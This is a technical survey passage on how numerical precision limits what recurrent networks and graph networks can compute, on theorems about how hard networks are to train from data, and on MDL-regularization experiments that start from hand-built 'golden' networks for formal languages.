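Rounding the input can still prevent a network from computing what a logic program does, even though the target need not be continuous, which is otherwise the main obstacle. In the program "p if q(X)", p should become true if any q(n) is true. If only q(n) is true, the code is 4^(−(n+2)), and the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is 4⁻⁵³⁷. From n = 536 onwards the code rounds to 0, which is also the code for the interpretation in which everything is false. No network can then give the right answer for both interpretations, however well it computes the rounded function.

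### Turing machines and finite automata

Nowak and colleagues point out that two well-known results about recurrent networks, which appear to contradict each other, are both correct but assume different arithmetic. *Some Recent Results on Computing With "Neural Nets"* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reports that recurrent networks with rational weights can do everything a Turing machine can. Others have proved that recurrent networks are only as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

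Siegelmann and Sontag use units that compute a weighted sum and cut it off at −1 and 1. Their networks store information in the digits of a state, using a Cantor set as the logic programming embedding does. The gaps in the set let the network read a digit without infinite precision. They simulate a universal Turing machine with roughly 1,000 units and attribute the network's power to the unbounded precision of the state, which serves as the infinite tape. If the units output only the sign of their sum, the network has finitely many states and is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

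Suppose a network has to check whether a string of a's followed by b's has equally many of each. It starts at x = 0, replaces x with x/4 + 1/4 for every a and with 4x − 1 for every b, and accepts if x is 0 at the end. With exact numbers, this works for strings of any length. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, the state after 28 a's is the same as after 27, so the network accepts 28 a's followed by 27 b's and rejects 28 a's followed by 28 b's.

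A counter that adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b would work up to a count of 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. It needs one more bit each time the count doubles, while the first method needs two more bits for every a. In *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) call these logarithmically and linearly bounded precision, respectively. A counter needs so few bits because it keeps only a total. An interpretation can make any combination of atoms true, so in general it needs a bit for each atom.

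The difference also affects whether one can predict that a network will settle. Siegelmann and Sontag note that no algorithm can decide, for every network with rational weights, whether it ever reaches an equilibrium from a given starting state. On a computer with fixed precision, an algorithm can in principle decide this, because a network that receives no further input must eventually repeat a state, after which it either stays in that state or cycles. However, a network whose state consists of just two 64-bit numbers may pass through up to 2¹²⁸ states before repeating one.

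### Arithmetic as part of the model

Nowak and colleagues argue that a claim about what a recurrent network can compute is incomplete until it specifies the arithmetic. That means stating which numbers are available, how the machine rounds, what happens when a result is too large, and in what order the operations take place. They object to analysing a network with real numbers and allowing for a small error at the end, because over arbitrarily long inputs the errors can accumulate without limit. (A contraction prevents exactly this, which is why the theorem for acyclic programs escapes the objection.)

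Once the arithmetic is fixed and finite, each input symbol corresponds to a map from states to states. The *transition monoid* is the set of all maps that input sequences can produce, including the map that changes nothing. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s has two states. A 1 exchanges them and a 0 leaves them alone, so its transition monoid is "exchange" and "do nothing". A latch, which stores one bit, also has two states, but its maps are "go to A", "go to B" and "do nothing". Repeating "exchange" keeps changing the state, whereas applying any of the latch's maps a second time in a row has no effect.

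A network can solve a recognition task only if the transition monoid of the smallest machine for that task occurs inside the network's own monoid, possibly after merging some of the network's maps. So if none of the maps in a kind of network can produce a cycle, that kind of network cannot count.

Nowak and colleagues apply this to diagonal state-space models, a family that includes the language-model architecture Mamba. Each state variable is updated as z′ = az + b, where a and b depend on the current input but not on the layer's other state variables.

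Suppose a is never negative and the numbers are floating-point. Multiplying by a, adding b and rounding never reverse the order of two values. So if an update raises z, repeating it can only raise z further or leave it unchanged, and because there are finitely many values, z eventually stops changing. The same is true if the update lowers z. After enough 1s, reading another 1 changes nothing, so the network cannot tell whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s, however many layers it has.

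With unsigned integers, which wrap around to 0 after the largest value, the same formula can count. In a 4-bit example, the state starts at 15, and every 1 adds 8 modulo 16. The state alternates between 15 and 7, so it records whether the number of 1s is even. This refutes an earlier claim that no such model with finite precision can track this. That claim rested on an unstated assumption that the numbers were floating-point.

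The paper's abstract says that integer arithmetic makes it possible to count modulo every even number, but its proofs rule out every modulus that is not a power of 2, including even numbers such as 6, for both integer and floating-point arithmetic. The restriction on a also matters, because if a can be −1, floating-point models can track odd and even by flipping the sign of z.

A network for the program "p if not p" must also alternate forever, switching p on and off. A diagonal model with floating-point numbers and no negative multipliers settles into one state when it receives no further input, so it cannot alternate, no matter how an observer decodes its states.

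Rounding rules can also let a network compute functions that its formula does not express in exact arithmetic. Suppose a machine clamps every result to the range from −7 to 7. Subtracting 7 and then adding 7 leaves 3 unchanged, but turns −3 into 0, because the intermediate result of −10 is clamped to −7. These two steps compute ReLU, although without clamping they are linear and cancel out. Nowak and colleagues use this to show that a network with a purely linear formula can simulate any finite automaton if the clamping happens at the right points.

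### Exact matches between networks and logics

With finitely many states, one can also ask for an exact translation between networks and logical rules. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) gives one for networks of any shape with floating-point numbers and unlimited running time. Each network has an equivalent logic program, and each program has an equivalent network, whereas the 1994 construction went only from programs to networks. The programs' rules update true-or-false variables together in each round, much as T_P does. But the natural variables in such a translation are individual digits of the network's numbers, so they need not correspond to concepts an observer would recognise.

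In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for networks that run on graphs. Each node holds a short list of numbers. In each round, every node uses the same rule to compute a new list from its own list and its neighbours' lists. A node accepts if its list is ever one of those designated as accepting.

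With floating-point numbers, these networks can express exactly the same node properties as the graded modal substitution calculus, a rule-based logic. Its rules can refer to a node's labels, to the current truth values at that node, and to whether at least k neighbours satisfy a condition.

The even/odd program fits this logic if there is one node for each number from 0 to N, with n − 1 as the only neighbour of n:

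```
E := (no neighbour) or (O at some neighbour)
O := not E
```

If E and O start false everywhere, each round is exactly one application of T_P to the atoms up to N. In the network that computes this, each node stores e, o and a fixed number z, which is 1 at the node for 0 and 0 elsewhere. The new e is z plus the neighbour's o, capped at 1, and the new o is 1 − e. All the numbers are 0 or 1, so there are no rounding errors, and the same small rule works for every N. Memory is still limited, however, because the graph needs another node for each additional number.

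A node that accepts as soon as O is true would wrongly classify 0 as odd, because the atom o(0) is true after the first application of T_P and false from then on. Ahvonen and colleagues extend their theorem to other acceptance conditions, including one that accepts a node when it reaches an accepting fixed point, which would give the supported model. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025) relates networks with a further halting condition to a logic with fixed-point operators.

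The floating-point result makes the realistic assumption that a node adds up its neighbours' values in increasing order, which means the total eventually stops growing. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of ones stops at 2²⁴, so a node cannot distinguish 2²⁴ neighbours from any larger number. Networks with exact real numbers and unrestricted update functions have no such limit, and the matching logic allows infinitely long "or" statements. These networks can test whether the number of neighbours belongs to any given set of whole numbers, even one that no algorithm can decide.

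Ahvonen and colleagues prove that this extra power disappears for a large class of properties, those definable in monadic second-order logic, which allows statements about all nodes and all sets of nodes. Networks with real numbers can express such a property if and only if networks with floating-point numbers can. The floating-point format may depend on the property, though. With one fixed format and a fixed number of values per node, networks can have only finitely many distinct behaviors.

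*Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* (Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2026) shows that recurrent graph networks over the reals compute the same functions as circuits that add and multiply real numbers and carry some values over to the next round. This approach avoids the question of how to encode real numbers. The match is also exact, but both the networks and the circuits are idealised machines.

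### Where a fixed network stores a program

Precision matters most for the theorem of Abadie and colleagues, in which a recurrent network of fixed size with bounded weights approximates any continuous function if it runs long enough. The theorem covers the embedded operator of every acyclic logic program with an injective level mapping. The networks for two such programs can have the same number of units and the same starting state, and both receive only x as input, so only their weights can distinguish the programs. Since the weights are bounded, the difference must be in their digits rather than their size, a consequence that Abadie and colleagues do not draw.

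In the construction by Abadie and colleagues, the constant that holds the list of polynomials uses two bits per symbol, so rounding it to 53 bits would leave about 26 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag also store all the information about a function in a single weight, and they use this to show that networks with real weights can compute every function on binary strings, including functions that no algorithm computes.

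At finite precision, a network of fixed size can represent only a limited number of programs, however it stores them. A network with 5,320 hidden units has about 28 million weights, which take up 1.8 billion bits at 64 bits each. There are 2ⁿ programs that only list some of n atoms as facts. When n is above 1.8 billion, these programs outnumber the possible networks of this size, so such networks cannot represent them all.

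Storing the program in the digits of a constant makes such a network harder to interpret. Unlike in the 1994 construction, the units and connections can be the same for every program, so an observer would have to decode those digits to find out which program the network runs.

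## Theorems on whether the network can be learned from data

Someone who does not know a logic program's rules has to train a network on examples of what T_P does. Several theorems address learnability (whether training can find good weights with a feasible amount of data and computation), and many of them are negative.

### Counting weights and counting examples

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) compares how fast the error can fall as a network gains weights with how fast it can fall as a training algorithm receives more data.

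A function on the d-dimensional unit cube has *approximation rate* α if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights stays within n^(−α) of it everywhere. The networks have at most ℓ layers, and here no weight exceeds a fixed size. (Barron's bound is also a rate of this kind, but for average error.)

Suppose an algorithm looks up an unknown function at m points and returns an approximation. It achieves a *sample rate* of β if, for some constant C, its error is at most C·m^(−β) for *every* function with approximation rate α. Let β* be the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

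One might expect β* to equal α, since n observations should determine about n unknown weights. This reasoning works for approximation by polynomials. For networks with at least three layers and uniform error, however, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that

β* = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋)

where ⌊ℓ/2⌋ is ℓ/2 rounded down. However large α is, β* stays below 1/d, and if the number of layers has no limit, it is zero.

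With five inputs, three layers and α = 10, β* is 2/11. Reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes about 26% more weights but about 316,000 times as many examples. This holds even for algorithms that use randomness and unlimited computing time, so a better optimiser would not help. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that penalising large weights, a common remedy, would not help either.

Average error is easier to control. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, measure the error by averaging its p-th power over the cube and taking the p-th root. With p = 2 this is the root-mean-square error, and as p grows it approaches the largest error. They prove that

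β* ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋)

but leave open whether any algorithm reaches this bound. In the example, it limits the rate for p = 2 to 0.68, while Grohs and Voigtlaender show that a rate of about 0.45 is possible. A tenfold reduction in root-mean-square error therefore takes somewhere between 30 and 160 times as many examples. For a network with feedback, though, the uniform error is the one that matters.

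### A spike between the sample points

Suppose an algorithm has evaluated the function at m points, and center a cube of side 2r at each one, where r = ¼·m^(−1/d). The cubes fill at most m(2r)^d = 2^(−d) of the d-dimensional unit cube, which is at most half. A point chosen uniformly at random from the unit cube therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of differing from every sample point by more than r in at least one coordinate.

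Now let g be a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike at such a location. The algorithm receives only zeros whether the function is g or −g, so it must return the same answer for both. At the tip of the spike, g and −g differ by twice the spike's height, so for at least one of them the error is at least the spike's height.

The spike cannot be arbitrarily high, because g must itself have approximation rate α. With bounded weights, a network with n weights and ℓ layers can produce slopes of order n^⌊ℓ/2⌋. If it is too small to produce the spike, it can do little better than output zero, and its error is then the height h. So h can be at most about n^(−α) for the largest such n. A spike of width 1/M has a slope of about hM, which gives

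hM ≈ n^⌊ℓ/2⌋ and h ≈ n^(−α), so h ≈ M^(−α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋))

The gaps between sample points allow M to be of order m^(1/d), and substituting this gives the rate for uniform error. For average error, the spike fills only about 1/m of the cube, which contributes the extra 1/p.

In a logic program, a long rule can have the same effect as the spike. Suppose a rule's head is the atom at level 20 and its body specifies a truth value for each of the 19 atoms below. The rule affects only interpretations with exactly that combination of truth values. If the examples do not include the combination, they fit the program equally well with and without the rule. Being certain about the first 20 atoms of an arbitrary acyclic program with an injective level mapping therefore requires an example for each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations.

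This result looks much better when stated as a rate, although each further atom doubles the number of examples needed. Suppose the learner has N = 2ᵏ examples, one for each combination of truth values of the first k atoms. Every interpretation agrees with one of these examples on those atoms, so that example gives the correct output up to level k + 1, and the error in the base-4 embedding is at most 1/(12N²). This sample rate of 2 is above the limit of 1/d = 1 because the learner knows that the program is acyclic and needs answers only at the codes of interpretations. Reading n atoms requires an error below about 4^(−n), so N must grow in proportion to 2ⁿ.

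### Hiding a spike below the rounding threshold

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network can output exactly zero throughout a region. A tanh network cannot do this unless it is zero everywhere. However, a computer rounds very small numbers to zero, and *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) uses this rounding to hide a spike in a tanh network.

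The first layers of their network produce a broad bump that is positive inside a small cube and negative outside a slightly larger one. The next layers repeatedly apply the map x → tanh(ax) with a > 1, which drives positive values towards a fixed point x* and negative values towards −x*. The last layer adds a constant that cancels −x*, leaving a spike whose value outside the larger cube is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

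For example, consider tanh networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers of weights, 45 units in each hidden layer and no weight above 2, on a machine that rounds values below 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero. Every algorithm that uses at most 10⁷¹ samples has an expected uniform error of at least 0.49 on some network of this kind. The target network has only about 21,000 weights, and the algorithm may know its exact architecture, so the approximation error can be zero.

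Ordinary 64-bit numbers can represent values far smaller than 10⁻⁶⁹. Grohs and Trödler report that the example still works with a threshold of 10⁻³⁰⁶, but only for up to 10¹³ samples. Adding a constant to the network's output makes the spike easier to hide, because 64-bit numbers near 1 are precise to only about 16 decimal digits.

The theorem is about feedforward networks, but the layers that sharpen the spike all apply the same map, as a recurrent network does at each step, so recurrence alone seems unlikely to remove the obstacle.

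### Fitting a network with three units

Even with enough data, computing the weights can be hard. Blum and Rivest proved this for a very small network in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden threshold units connected to all the inputs, and a threshold unit for the output. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds reproduce a given list of examples is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in n unless P = NP.

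The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into training data. Set splitting is the problem of deciding whether a set of objects can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a whole subset from a given list. For example, with three objects and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the network should output 0 for the inputs 100, 010 and 001, which represent single objects. It should output 1 for 110 and 011, which represent the subsets, and for 000.

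Suppose the output unit turns on only when both hidden units are on. Each single object must then turn off at least one hidden unit, which divides the objects into two groups. If objects 1 and 2 both turned off the same unit, that unit would also be off for 110, since it is on for 000 and either weight alone is negative enough to turn it off. But the output for 110 has to be 1, so objects 1 and 2 can't both be in the same group. For the same reason, no listed subset can lie within one group. Conversely, the solution {1, 3} and {2} gives working hidden units, with weights (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3) and threshold −½ for both. Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples to rule out any other kind of output unit.

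The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time training algorithm fails on some sets of examples. It does not establish how often such sets arise, and it applies to a fixed network that must fit the examples exactly. Allowing some errors does not necessarily help, since Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Judd that, for more irregular networks, getting two-thirds of the examples right is also NP-complete.

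Changing the network can make fitting the examples much easier. For a variant whose output unit turns on when exactly one hidden unit is on, the problem is also NP-complete if inputs may take three values. But Blum and Rivest show that a single threshold unit can classify any data that this network can, provided the unit also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. Linear programming finds the unit's weights in polynomial time.

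Fitting the training data is also easy if the network has one hidden unit for each example whose output should be 1, and each unit turns on only for that example's input. Finding a small network that fits is hard. The large network is a lookup table that outputs 0 for every input combination not in the training data.

### Gradients over many steps

In practice, most training follows the gradient, changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In a recurrent network, an early state affects the final error only through all the states in between. Let J(t) be the Jacobian at step t, the table of derivatives of the state h(t) with respect to h(t−1). By the chain rule,

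∂h(T)/∂h(k) = J(T) · J(T−1) · … · J(k+1)

The gradient for a weight is a sum over all steps k, and the term for step k contains the product of the Jacobians from step k to the final step T. If every Jacobian multiplies distances by at most λ < 1, the product's norm is at most λ^(T−k), so early steps contribute very little to the gradient. If the Jacobians stretch distances, the product can grow exponentially, and a single update may move the weights much too far. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, describe vanishing and exploding gradients as the two widely known problems in training these networks.

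Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, connect vanishing gradients to memory. Their simplest example is a single unit,

x(t) = tanh(w·x(t−1) + u(t))

where u(t) is the input. If w is above 1 and the input is zero, the unit has two attractors, one positive and one negative, so it can store one bit. At an attractor x*, the Jacobian is the number w(1 − x*²), which is below 1. The following values come from these formulas:

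| w | Attractors | Largest steady opposing input before the bit flips | Factor per step | Product over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | ±0.859 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | ±0.958 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The more noise the memory can withstand, the faster the gradient vanishes, because a state that returns to its attractor after a disturbance also loses the small changes that gradient descent uses to assign credit. At x = 0, on the border between the two attractors, the factor is w, so the product would grow if the state stayed there.

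Bengio and colleagues prove a general version for networks that store information in *hyperbolic* attractors, near which small deviations decay exponentially. Such a system can resist noise or allow efficient training by gradient descent, "but not both". The theorem doesn't cover networks that store information in other ways, for example in a counter whose derivative is exactly 1, but noise accumulates in such a counter.

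For an acyclic logic program, vanishing gradients may do little harm. Each example covers one application of T_P, so the gradient does not pass through many steps. Even if the only training signal is the supported model at the end of a long run, the last few steps contain most of the relevant information, because every step uses the same weights and the final state does not depend on the initial one. Vanishing gradients become a problem when the correct output depends on much earlier steps.

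### Memory that fades slowly

Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure how much harder long memory makes approximation and training. They study linear targets in continuous time,

y(t) = ∫ ρ(s) x(t−s) ds, over all s ≥ 0

where the memory function ρ(s) determines how strongly the output depends on the input from s time units ago. In the simplest case, a linear recurrent network with m units has a memory function of the form

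a₁e^(−w₁s) + … + aₘe^(−wₘs)

in which each unit forgets at its own rate wᵢ. Li and colleagues prove that linear recurrent networks can approximate every target of this kind uniformly over all time, as long as the total area under |ρ| is finite.

Suppose ρ(s) decays only like s^(−1−ω), where a small ω means long memory. Ignoring inputs older than T causes an error of order T^(−ω), so a tolerance of ε requires T to be about ε^(−1/ω). Li and colleagues use this to estimate that the network needs ω·ε^(−1/ω) units. For ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, the estimate is 10 units when ω = 1 but a billion when ω = 0.1. They call this exponential growth the "curse of memory".

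However, the estimate is only an upper bound, and Li and colleagues leave open whether so many units are necessary. Far fewer are enough for some targets, such as those with the memory function ω(1 + s)^(−1−ω). This function is an average of exponentials whose rates are spread over many orders of magnitude, and two rates per factor of ten reproduce it to within about 0.3%. With ω = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the relevant times extend to about 10¹⁰, so a few dozen units are enough. Any exponential growth in the number of units required must therefore come from less regular memory functions.

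*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) shows that state-space models with nonlinear functions between their layers are universal approximators, but their memory still decays exponentially. The paper defines the curse of memory differently, as the principle that linear recurrent networks can approximate a target only if its memory decays exponentially. This principle requires an additional condition, such as a common lower limit on the networks' decay rates. The theorem of Li and colleagues implies that, without such a condition, networks can approximate power-law memory by using units that decay more and more slowly.

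The result on training time is a genuine lower bound. Li and colleagues add a single burst of memory, centred 1/ω time units in the past, to a target that the network already fits at short delays. When the network changes a rate wᵢ, the effect on its memory at delay s is proportional to s·e^(−wᵢs), which is tiny at s = 1/ω. The error is large, but the gradient is almost zero. For sufficiently small ω, the time that gradient descent needs to change the error noticeably is at least of order

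ω² · e^(c/ω)

for some positive constant c. If c were 1, doubling the delay from 10 to 20 would multiply this time by about 5,500. The proof assumes a linear network with separate units, random noise as input and infinitely small training steps. In their simulations, nonlinear networks with a standard optimiser also stalled on such targets.

### Targets that are easier than the worst case

These bounds concern the hardest functions in very large classes, and realistic targets may be much easier to learn. Grohs and Voigtlaender state that their conclusion applies if "the only available information" is that networks approximate the function well. A learner usually knows more about the function, or can make a reasonable guess.

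Knowing more about a logic program in advance can greatly reduce the number of interpretations needed to learn it. Suppose that, as in the even/odd program, the new value of each atom depends on at most one atom below it. The atom at level 20 then has only 40 possible update rules: it is always true, always false, or a copy or negation of one of the 19 atoms below. Six well-chosen interpretations are enough to distinguish all 40 and to identify the rules for those 19 atoms, whereas an arbitrary acyclic program needs 524,288. If the interpretations are chosen by coin tosses, sixteen are enough with a probability above 99%.

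The learner that needs only six examples searches a short list of rules. But a network that fits the same examples may still be wrong about other interpretations, unless its architecture or training favours rules with one atom.

Learning from limited data remains a problem even when the worst case is replaced with an average over all functions. In *Networks with Finite VC Dimension*, Kůrková and Sanguineti (2025) study networks that can produce relatively few different labellings of a large dataset. This keeps their error on a random sample close to their error on all the data, but it also prevents them from fitting most labellings. If all two-class labellings of a million data points are equally likely, the paper's bound implies that the probability that any three-layer ReLU network with 2,000 weights gets more than three-quarters of the labels right is below e^(−20,000). The same networks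 may do very well if the labellings that occur in practice are concentrated near functions they can compute. Successful learning from limited data therefore depends on a match between the task and the network, which a universal approximation theorem does not provide.

Better designs can also make long memory easier to learn. The theorem on training time assumes that the delay is long compared with the memory of the starting network. Suppose instead that one unit starts with a decay rate of ω and an output weight of zero. At delay 1/ω, its exponential is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the gradient for its output weight is no longer tiny. Starting the units with a wide range of decay rates provides a suitable one even when the delay isn't known in advance. El Hihi and Bengio use a related idea in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, where some units operate on a slower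 time scale. If a unit changes only every ten steps, a path through it over 100 steps contains ten factors. If each factor is 0.62, their product is about 0.008, compared with about 10⁻²¹ for 100 factors.

Making the network larger can make training computationally easier. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song that gradient descent succeeds on recurrent networks with sufficiently many units, and one by Hardt, Ma and Recht that gradient descent can recover a stable linear system. The lower bounds on how much data is needed still apply to larger networks, because they hold for every algorithm. Zhao cautions that proofs for very wide networks often cover only "lazy" training, in which the features that the hidden units compute barely change. Such a proof may explain why training fits the examples, but not how hidden units could come to represent the atoms or rules of a program.

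## Training experiments in which a correct network is known to exist

A trained network may give wrong answers because its architecture cannot compute the right ones, the training objective favours a different network, the search for weights has stalled, or there are too few examples. If someone has already built a correct network with the same architecture, a lack of expressive power cannot be the cause.

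Take parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Starting from h = 0, a recurrent network with two ReLU units can compute

h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) − x(t)) + ReLU(x(t) − h(t−1))

which flips h when the input x(t) is 1 and leaves it alone when the input is 0. Every value is 0 or 1, so there is no rounding error, and h is correct for strings of any length. If a larger ReLU network of this kind fails to learn parity, the failure lies in the training.

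An experimenter can also start training at the correct weights, which removes the need to search for them. If the network then gets worse at the task while its score on the training objective improves, the problem is the objective.

### Six languages and four objectives

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) runs this test on six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a grammar. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. It needs one counter for aⁿbⁿ (a's followed by equally many b's), two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and one for Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket and needs a stack, a memory from which the last item stored comes out first. The other two are nested sums of 1s and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs chase dogs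 dogs chase".

For each language there is a "golden" recurrent network whose predicted probabilities match those of the grammar. In aⁿbⁿ, for example, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by a b with probability 0.3, so a golden network must output those probabilities while it reads a's. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, and the network must count down the remaining b's. Three of the golden networks come from earlier work, a genetic search found the one for Dyck-1, and Abudy and colleagues built the other two by hand and confirmed them by testing rather than by proof.

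Encoding a symbol that the network predicted with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so better predictions need fewer bits. For aⁿbⁿ the lowest possible average is 2.94 bits per string, all of it due to uncertainty about n. One training objective is the total number of bits needed to encode the training strings. Two others add a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2).

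The fourth objective, minimum description length (MDL), is

|H| + |D:H|

where |D:H| is again the cost of the training strings and |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network itself. That includes its units, connections and activation functions, and each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is cheap because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 is expensive because it is 1117/50,000, although it is smaller. L1 and L2 would charge more for 0.1. They therefore do little to stop a network from storing training data in the digits of small weights, just as some of the universal approximation constructions store a whole function in the digits of one constant.

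The general argument for preferring short descriptions is that few predictors have them, so one that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by accident. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors have a description of k bits or fewer. The golden network for aⁿbⁿ takes 139 bits. For yes-or-no predictions, about 10,000 independent examples are enough to be 95% sure that every 139-bit network that fits them all is wrong less than 1% of the time. This guarantee covers only new examples from the same source, so it does not extend to much longer strings.

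### Which objectives keep the golden network

In the main experiment, Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to networks and keeps those that score better. The algorithm could change the architecture as well as the weights. The starting population contained one golden network among random ones. Each run used 500 training strings and lasted up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours. For the objective without a penalty, they capped |H| at three times the golden network's value.

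The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's loss on the test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means that the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurs.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 13.0* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 15.1* |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 12.5* |
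| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0* | 1.4* | 7.0* |
| Toy English | 2.0* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 39.4* |

Except with MDL, the selected networks fit the training strings better than the golden network and the test strings worse, which is overfitting. Without a penalty, the Toy English network cost 4.0% less than the optimum on the training strings and 39.4% more on the test strings. (The small negative value for nested sums is possible because the test set stops at length 40, so a network can gain by giving too little probability to longer strings.)

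The asterisks matter more than the percentages next to them. An event with predicted probability zero has infinite loss, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each such zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a loss of about 33 bits. The 11.4% gap for aⁿbⁿ with L2 regularization is about a third of a bit per string. If the zeros account for all of it, they affect about 1% of strings, and replacing them with 10⁻²⁰ would roughly double the gap.

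A small gap does not prove that a network is correct either. The test set for aⁿbⁿ extends 1,000 values of n beyond the training data, but each string counts in proportion to its probability. Values of n above 30 have a total probability of about 0.00002, so a network that gave probability zero to all those strings would have a gap of only 0.03%. This weakness of average error also made the guarantees for discontinuous logic programs so poor.

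MDL clearly gives the best results, but they do not fully show that it selects perfect solutions over approximations. The Toy English network it selected rules out a grammatical continuation. For Dyck-2, the selected network takes 327 bits and the training data another 2,130, for a total of 2,457. A separate run found a 490-bit network that fits as well as the golden one, with a total of 2,612. The search was therefore right to select the approximation, because it has the better MDL score. If the correct network's advantage per string were the same as on the test set, it would take roughly 3,500 training strings, rather than 500, for its better predictions to make up for its extra length.

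That separate run belongs to a second experiment, in which every network started as a copy of the golden network and only the weights could change. The MDL networks stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on all six languages, and none of their results had an asterisk. The other objectives did almost as well on the three counting languages, with gaps of at most 1.3%. The differences were large on the languages with more complex structure, such as Toy English, where the gap was 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

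All of these results come from a single random seed, so they do not indicate how much the gaps would vary between runs.

### Gradient descent from the golden weights

Gradient descent requires an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, and the length of a fraction does not. Abudy and colleagues therefore left MDL out of their third experiment. They trained the golden networks for the three counting languages for 1,000 passes through the data, using λ = 1 for both penalties. The gaps from the optimum, again in per cent, were:

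| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every network drifted away from its golden weights and got worse. With L2, some drift is inevitable. Given unlimited data, the prediction loss is flat at the golden weights, but the penalty still has a slope of 2λw for each weight w. The golden network therefore cannot be a minimum of the combined objective unless all its weights are zero. The same reasoning applies to L1. The experiment adds a measure of how much worse the networks get, but this depends on λ, for which Abudy and colleagues report only one value. In most runs with a penalty, the fit to the *training* strings also got worse, which suggests that λ was too large rather than that the networks overfitted.

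Without a penalty, the drift was at most 0.2 percentage points, but the number of bits needed to write down the Dyck-1 weights rose from 148 to 4,876. Gradient descent had turned simple fractions into long decimals while hardly changing what the network computed. A fairer measure of length might add fewer bits for digits that don't affect the network's output.

### Finding the network from a random start

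The golden-start experiments test whether training with a given objective preserves a correct network, which is easier than finding one. Lan, Geyer and colleagues had already trained recurrent networks with an MDL objective on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, addition and several similar tasks (*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2021). Many of the resulting networks were small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove them correct for every input, which no test set can establish. But according to Abudy and colleagues, the search failed on Dyck-2.

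Abudy and colleagues blame the objective for such failures in general, because the architectures are expressive and the optimisers effective. They cite *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), which found the same pattern on aⁿbⁿ with LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells have gates that control what they store. L1 and L2 did not lead to the correct network, even when training the weights could have reached it. Only MDL had its minimum at the correct network.

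However, a better objective may not be enough. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a description-length objective that gradient descent can minimise. It replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution and charges less for a weight whose precise value is unimportant. They used it to train transformers, the attention-based architecture of current language models, on parity:

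| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the network (bits) | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | prediction cost only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| set by hand | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

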